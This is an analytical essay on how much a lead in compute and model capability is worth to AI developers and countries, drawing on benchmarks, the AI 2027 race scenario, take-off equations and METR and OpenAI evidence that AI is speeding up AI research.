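Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November 2026 with 65 points. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). The model generated 275 million tokens, almost four times its competitors' median. At $40 per million output tokens, these cost about $11,000 (own calculation), compared with $2,437 for Kimi K3 in July, though the index's tests may have changed since. Some buyers evidently accept a premium of this size, but Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects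 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses, but sees a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects.

Anthropic also sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The faster version has the same capability, so part of what the market pays for at the frontier is speed.

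Downloads of free models support the same conclusion. CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, noted some years ago that users and developers preferred models of intermediate size even when the same provider offered larger and better ones for free, though these cost more to run. In CSET's example, increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and even a trillion dollars would have raised it only to 90%.

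Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the value of frontier models is concentrated in a few fields, and that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their 206-task benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as real estate and covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

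Epoch AI got a different ranking when it tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 left about half as much of the work undone (18% against 35%, own calculation). Models with about the same index score can evidently differ enough for an employer to notice.

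It is less clear how much that difference is worth. Neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks. If a person must redo the work anyway, the 17 points are worth nothing, but if the person only has to finish it, those points may save hours. There were also few tasks, with only eleven in the first round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. In a few weeks Anthropic's score rose by 17 points and OpenAI's did not rise, while both companies moved up the index.

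Specialisation explains part of this. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. On the index, a twofold compute ratio produces a gap of about three points (own calculation, *k* = 0.168). The choice of developer can therefore matter more than a small compute advantage to a customer who buys AI only for software engineering.

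### When the better system takes the prize

In the cases so far, a better model produces somewhat more value. In a contest, it takes value from the other side, and the size of the gain depends on the chance of winning. On a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, Fable 5.2 scored 1,271 Elo and the next model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 1,204, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). Under the Elo formula, a 67-point lead gives a 60% chance of winning a single comparison. If one comparison decided a contract, the better model's owner could expect 60% of the contract's value and the rival 40%.

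A buyer who tests thoroughly will almost always choose the better model, even with that modest edge. If the contract goes to whichever model wins the majority of 101 independent comparisons, the better model gets it about 97% of the time (own calculations). In this case a small margin does capture most of the value, and a larger one could add very little, because it could only raise the chance of winning from about 97% to 100%.

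A crowded field weakens the effect. Against five rivals who are all 67 points behind, the better model wins a single comparison 23% of the time, and each rival wins 15%. With the 500 points that tenfold compute brought in Hex, it would still win 78% (own calculations, using the lottery). A small margin also loses its force if

- luck or the skill of the people using the models decides the outcome,
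- the buyer weighs price as well as quality,
- both sides play perfectly and the game allows draws, or
- the weaker side can enter more often.

The last of these is easy to work out if entries are independent. In the lottery, two entries hold twice as many tickets as one, so a follower that is 67 points behind needs one and a half entries for each of the leader's to draw level. A follower that is 500 points behind needs 18 (own calculations). But extra entries need compute, and the leader has more of that too.

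### Ten times as many workers

Altman asks readers to imagine a fairly junior AI software engineer, and then 1,000 or a million of them. Most of the value in this example comes from the number of engineers, which depends on inference compute and hardly at all on the logarithm in the first premise.

This is the central argument of Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025). China can gather enough chips for a competitive model and still be unable to run it for a whole economy, just as a factory with few production lines can build one excellent product but not many. Heim argues that with about ten times China's compute, the United States can put about ten times as many AI workers into drug discovery, logistics and research. (In the commentary's own chart, the United States has 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 by this report's calculation.) Heim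 expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025. They didn't, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

This depends on both sides running models that cost about the same. Li and Bye calculate that the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if it ran today's best models, or 8 billion if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. A country with a tenth of the hardware could therefore run 800 million workers on the cheaper model, more than its rival could run on the best ones (own calculation). Those workers would be worse, and comparing their numbers doesn't measure by how much.

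The same trade-off exists within one company. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many parameters, so the same chips can run only about a third as many copies of it. The larger model is the better choice only if each copy is worth more than about three times as much as a copy of the smaller one, which requires a θ above 0.5 (own calculation). No direct measurement of θ for ordinary work is close to 0.5, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice to use the cheaper model by default.

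Ten times as many workers produce ten times as much only while there is enough for them to do. Suppose AI workers do the same jobs as people, are equally productive, and share a fixed stock of buildings and machines with them. Suppose also that output grows with the total workforce to the power 0.57, the labour share that Merali uses. If the follower's AI workers equal 1% of its human workforce and the leader's equal 10%, the leader gains 9.8 times as much extra output as the follower. If they equal 100% and 1,000%, it gains only 6 times as much (own calculations, for economies of equal size). The value of having more AI workers is therefore nearly proportional to compute while they are few relative to the human workforce, but becomes less so as their number grows.

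Demand could run out sooner. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the new hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At the recent growth rate, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, prices will fall and some agents will sit idle. For now, supply is short. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so a country or company with spare capacity in 2026 can sell it.

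If the leader has ten times the follower's compute for both training and inference, running costs are equal, and θ is 0.03 to 0.06, as in Merali's experiments, the leader's AI produces about 11 times as much value as the follower's. Nearly all of that comes from having ten times as many AI workers, and better models add only 6 to 16% (own calculation). With θ = 0.454, as for long tasks, better models would nearly triple the total. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* leaves the economic side of this question to future work, because the answer probably varies a great deal between fields.

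### Where a small margin has a limit

A small capability margin has limited economic value in most current office work. Once a cheap model does a job to the required standard, a better one adds little, and it can add even less if a person checks or rewrites the output. Competition also limits what a leader can charge. Its premium over the follower's price can't exceed the value of the difference between their models, and the follower's model keeps getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. At Altman's rate of tenfold a year, that price falls almost fourfold during a seven-month lead (own calculation).

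The limit is much higher, or absent, where success means finishing a task that no other model can finish. Long software projects and open research problems are the most likely cases. In these cases, Altman's second premise could be true over some range, although the only relevant measured slope, for task length, implies that value grows more slowly than compute. The evidence so far supports Ord's view of the return to each unit of compute and Altman's view that companies will keep paying for more.

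The strategic value of a margin depends more on what the other side can already do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model half a year behind the frontier, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked them out from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. A better American model doesn't remove that ability, and helps only if its owners use it to get patches to users faster. Attackers and defenders are then competing on speed, and a small margin can decide the outcome.

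The value of a lead also depends on how long the business it wins lasts. In a market where customers switch as soon as a rival catches up, a seven-month lead is worth seven months of extra sales. If being ahead on the day of the decision wins a five-year defence contract, the revenue continues for more than four years after the follower has matched the winning model.

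## The AI 2027 race: compute leads once AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI systems did most AI research, because the leader could then fit years of ordinary progress into those months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of a race under these conditions. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. China stays three to six months behind, although the United States has about five times as much AI compute.

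### From a fivefold ratio to a lag of three to six months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained the short lag in a follow-up essay. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. But many companies share each country's chips. Google, probably the largest user, had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

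According to the essay, a race depends on how much compute a single project has. In the scenario, China begins merging its companies' AI research in 2026, and the merged project gets 10% of the world's compute. American companies stay separate, and the largest has 15 to 20%. The compute ratio between the two leading projects is therefore only 1.5 to 2.

With *g* = 5 and private progress, these ratios give

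*T* = ln 1.5 / ln 5 = 0.25 years, or 3.0 months, and

*T* = ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

This is close to the scenario's own range. With shared progress and *a* = 3, the lead is 2 to 3 months (own calculations). A lower growth rate is more consistent with *R*, which counts each project's total compute here. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock of compute grows 2.25-fold and the company's share grows 1.5-fold. At that rate, the lead is 4 to 7 months with private progress and 2 to 4 months with shared progress (own calculations).

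The 10% share for China's project is somewhat high. Dean puts China's share of world compute at about 12%, and in the scenario the merged project controls almost half of that in mid-2026 and receives over 80% of new chips. By the end of 2027, the project would have about 8.5% of the world's compute. The ratio would then be 1.8 to 2.3, which still gives a lead of only 4 to 6 months with private progress (own calculations, *g* = 5). Merging projects affects the lead much more. If both countries pooled all their compute, the ratio would be 5 and the lead would be 12 months with private progress or 7 with shared progress (own calculations, *a* = 3).

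AI 2027 put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average since 2023. The scenario's reason for the lag staying short was that Chinese developers would merge into one project. By December 2026 they had not merged, and the largest American developers had about ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones.

Dean underestimated how fast the world would build chips. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, which fits Dean's forecast that the leading companies' shares of compute would rise.

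### What the authors changed later

The group's new model, published in December 2025 in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, forecasts when AI could replace a project's entire coding staff and how long AI would then take to surpass the best human researchers. With median inputs, it puts superhuman coding in 2032, while the older model had put it in 2027 or 2028. Most of the change came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less from new evidence.

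A later take-off would help China. In its essay, the AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American export controls remain as weakly enforced as they were, and in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict. With weak enforcement, it expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. On the new dates, AI would take over research just when the project expects the compute ratio to have lost most of its effect.

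### Faster research that reaches everyone

*AI 2027* measures the research feedback loop with a progress multiplier, *M*. If *M* is 2, a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in two weeks without AI. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which continues at its own rate. In the scenario, *M* is 1.5 in early 2026, and OpenBrain's next model can raise it to 3 by January 2027.

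If progress is shared, the follower gets the faster improvements too, and the time lead becomes

*T* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + *M* ln *a*).

With *R* = 10, *g* = 5, *a* = 3 and *M* = 5, this is

*T* = 2.303 / (1.609 + 5 × 1.099) = 0.32 years, or 3.9 months,

compared with 10.2 months without the speed-up. The capability gap doesn't change, because the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute.

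### Faster research that stays with its owner

If each side finds its own methods, then with *R* = 1.5 and *g* = 5 the follower repeats the leader's progress three months later. This remains true when AI does the research, because the follower's AI researchers match those the leader had three months earlier. The lead stays at three months, but the capability gap widens because the leader makes more progress in each successive month.

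In its essay on China, the AI Futures Project considers a 25-fold speed-up in AI research. At that speed, three months produce as much research as 75 months at the old pace, or just over six years. Because compute still grows at its usual rate, the total capability gain is smaller, equal to about 2.7 years of ordinary progress in compute and methods together (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

The table compares the two cases after research has settled at its new pace. Capability gaps are in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the index keeps rising in line with the logarithm of effective compute (own calculations, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

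| Progress multiplier | Shared, *R* = 10: lead | Shared, *R* = 10: gap | Private, *R* = 1.5: lead | Private, *R* = 1.5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 months | 12 points | 3.0 months | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 7.3 months | 12 points | 3.0 months | 5 points |
| 5 | 3.9 months | 12 points | 3.0 months | 9 points |
| 25 | 1.0 month | 12 points | 3.0 months | 38 points |

Without a feedback loop, a tenfold compute ratio produces a far larger gap than a ratio of 1.5. But at *M* = 25, a ratio of 1.5 with private methods produces a gap three times as large as a tenfold ratio with shared methods.

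With the multiplier, the earlier formula for methods that reach the follower after *d* years becomes

*T* = (ln *R* + *d* × *M* ln *a*) / (ln *g* + *M* ln *a*).

For a tenfold ratio and a three-month delay, the lead is 11.4 months at *M* = 1, 6.2 months at *M* = 5 and 3.8 months at *M* = 25 (own calculations). As research gets faster, the lead *T* approaches the delay *d*. With a strong feedback loop, the lead in months therefore depends mostly on how long methods take to spread and hardly at all on the compute ratio.

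### Research that feeds on itself at fixed compute

Both cases so far let compute keep growing, so the follower eventually gets the chips that the leader has today. If AI research took off within a year, new chips might arrive too slowly to make much difference. Suppose that each side's compute C stays fixed, that nothing leaks, and that the level of methods A grows as

dA/dt = K × C^q × A^(1+p).

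K is a constant. The exponent *q* measures how much adding compute speeds up research. The exponent *p* determines whether better methods make further progress faster or slower. It accounts for both the help from better AI researchers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *p* is above 0, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before.

To find how long take-off lasts, move A to one side:

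dA / A^(1+p) = K × C^q × dt.

Integrating from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

1 / (*p* × A₀^p) = K × C^q × *T*,

and therefore

*T* = 1 / (*p* × K × A₀^p × C^q).

The time to take-off is finite and proportional to C^(−q). A follower that starts with equally good methods but *R* times less compute needs *R*^q times as long. For *R* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and a leader that needs 12 months, this is

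12 × 10^0.5 = 12 × 3.16 = 38 months.

The follower takes off 26 months after the leader. If *p* is 0.5, then when the leader takes off, the follower's methods are only about twice as good as they were at the start (own derivation and calculations). The next table shows how much the results depend on *q*, again for a leader that needs 12 months to take off (own calculations).

| Compute ratio | Follower's time, *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
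|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.6 months | 14.7 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 17.0 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 16.7 months | 20.8 months | 36 months |
| 10 | 23.9 months | 37.9 months | 120 months |

With *q* = 0.5, the ratios in *AI 2027* put China three to five months behind, almost the same as with the basic formula. A tenfold ratio gives a gap of 26 months, compared with 17 months under the basic formula with private progress.

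This model is stylised, and its values of *q* are illustrative. Methods can't improve without limit, so take-off would end at some ceiling, which the follower would eventually reach too. Fixed compute is also a poor assumption over 38 months. If both sides' compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as in Dean's forecast for the leading company, the follower needs 25.5 months and the lead falls to 13.5 months. But a follower that starts with worse methods needs longer. If the leader's methods are already 4.8 times as efficient, as with a tenfold ratio and private progress, the time the follower needs with fixed compute rises from 38 to 83 months at *p* = 0.5 (own calculations).

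### Limits on experiments

The most common objection to a fast take-off is that testing ideas requires chips. The AI Futures Project largely accepts this. It assumes a talent pool 1,000 times larger, in which every AI is as productive as the best human researchers, but it estimates only a 25-fold speed-up because compute for experiments is limited. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5 to 10% to run its AI researchers.

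The essay uses the same figures to dismiss China's advantage in people, which it assumes for the sake of argument to be two- to fourfold. This dismissal is slightly too strong. If research speed rises as a constant power of the talent pool, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the talent implies an exponent of 0.47, so two to four times the talent would speed up research by 1.4 to 1.9 times (own calculation). The real effect is probably smaller, because the AIs in the example are better as well as more numerous, but it could still offset part of a compute ratio of 1.5 to 2.

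Researchers also do more than write code. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if half of a researcher's time goes to work that code can't replace, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

A shortage of compute for experiments, which means a higher *q* in the take-off equation, would slow both sides but make the compute ratio more important. At *q* = 1, a follower with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as long, instead of three times. People who doubt a fast take-off because compute is scarce should therefore expect a compute advantage to last longer once AI does the research.

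### Diminishing returns

A large multiplier on research speed can last only weeks, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. *AI 2027* gives an example in which, if human researchers would exhaust these improvements in 5 to 10 years, AI researchers working 100 times as fast would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days.

In the equation, the loop feeds on itself at fixed compute only if *p* is above 0. Before AI did much research, *p* was probably negative, and more compute was offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If methods improved threefold a year while compute grew fivefold, and *q* was 0.5, progress could stay steady only with *p* = −0.73 (own calculation: −0.5 × ln 5 / ln 3). On those figures, AI systems doing research must raise *p* by more than 0.73 to bring it above 0.

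Having more AI researchers may not be enough to stop progress at fixed compute from slowing down. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of methods lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With the exponent of 0.47, the extra researchers raise *p* only to about −0.27, so progress keeps slowing down (own calculation). The AI researchers would also have to become better at their work.

This agrees with the group's newer model, in which the fastest take-offs come from improving research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Take-off then depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more compute arrives. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates a 30% chance of getting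 from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

Forecasters outside the group were more doubtful. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely effective compute growth was to accelerate threefold before 2029. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports a median of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. The samples are tiny, and some participants interpreted the question differently.

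Even a feedback loop that fades can widen the capability gap. If compute is fixed and *p* is negative, the ratio between the two sides' methods settles at *R*^(q/|p|). For a tenfold compute ratio and *q* = 0.5, that limit is 4.8 at *p* = −0.73 and about 75 at *p* = −0.27 (own derivation). This assumes that each side keeps its progress private, which may be difficult.

### Leaks and stolen models

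The AI Futures Project thinks algorithmic secrets leak constantly through published papers, conversations with a rival's model and researchers who change jobs. It thinks this is why the large companies are all within about a year of each other. Governments could tighten security, but researchers isolated on a military base without their phones might quit, so too much secrecy would slow the leader down as well.

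Stealing a model's weights is harder and more valuable. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, a file of several terabytes, and expects only one chance because OpenBrain would improve its security afterwards. Stealing an early model, Agent-1, would speed up Chinese research by almost 50%. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures Project scenario, DeepCent is more than six months behind when Chinese hackers steal the weights of the next model, Agent-2.

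One can add a theft to the take-off equation by giving the follower the leader's present methods. If the leader then has *r* months left before take-off, the follower needs *r* × *R*^q months, and its delay is

*r* × (*R*^q − 1).

With *R* = 10 and *q* = 0.5, a complete theft nine months into the leader's 12-month take-off cuts the follower's delay from 26 months to 6.5. A theft one month before the end cuts it to about two months (own calculations). The follower therefore gains more by stealing later, provided that the leader's security doesn't improve in the meantime. It still can't catch up this way, because it has a tenth as many chips to run the stolen AI researchers on.

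Distillation works less well in such a race, because in the scenario OpenBrain uses new models for its own research before it releases them. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that frontier companies' advantage from using the best AIs in their own research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR was confident that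 faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

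Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The record on the public index rose by about 19 points a year from August 2025 to November 2026, also 1.4 times the 14 points a year since September 2024 (own calculation). The two periods overlap, so the true acceleration was probably somewhat larger.

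Outsiders can't check the central estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If the redacted methods would speed up rivals, some of Anthropic's progress is still private. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers, and progress on less well-defined work may be slower.

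METR's figure is for overall progress, so the multiplier for methods must be higher. With *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, methods must improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the growth of effective compute without faster compute growth. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, *M* is about 2.3. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, it is about 1.7 (own calculations). *AI 2027* had a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 to 3 in January 2027, so the original scenario has described this part of 2026 quite well, even though its authors later thought it too fast.

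According to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. This unevenness matters because, as AI speeds up some steps, the ones it does badly take up a growing share of researchers' time.

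OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI's compute had grown too. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

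The number of hours agents work would not by itself explain a doubling in the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress doubles when AI makes researchers about five times as fast, and interprets the AI Futures model as requiring them to be about eight times as fast. Even if each of OpenAI's agents were as good as a person, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday would make the workforce only 4.1 times as large (own calculation), and adding workers usually helps less than making the same workers faster. Either OpenAI's progress was less than twice as fast in August, or agents help in ways that hours don't measure.

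None of this establishes that *p* is above 0, which would mean that progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. A doubled pace shows only that AI helps with research. METR found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

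### A tenfold ratio at twice the pace

If the whole frontier moved twice as fast and progress were shared, a tenfold compute ratio would be worth half as many months:

*T* = ln 10 / (2 × ln 15) = 2.303 / 5.416 = 0.43 years, or 5.1 months.

With *a* = 6, the compute lead would be worth 4.1 months instead of 8.1, but the capability gap would still be about 12 points. At the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers, the lead is worth 7.3 months with *a* = 3 (own calculations).

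With private progress, the lead stays at 17 months, but the capability gap doubles from 20 to 40 points after 17 months at the faster pace (own calculation). A 40-point gap equals almost three years of progress at the old pace.

In a third scenario, only the leader speeds up, doubling its pace to 28 points a year while the follower continues at 14. After one year, the capability gap has grown from 12 points to 26, and the follower needs 22 months to reach the leader's present level, up from 10. But the backward-looking lag has risen only from 10 months to 11, because the leader covered those 26 points at its faster pace (own calculations, *R* = 10, *g* = 5, *a* = 3). The usual benchmark comparisons would therefore barely show the change in its first year.

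The published scores can't yet distinguish these cases. Alibaba's Qwen3 was at least 100 days behind the frontier in July 2025, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind a year later. If the lag stayed at four months while the frontier's pace rose from 14 to 19 points a year, the capability gap grew from about 4.7 to 6.3 points (own calculation), an increase smaller than the error in a single model's score.
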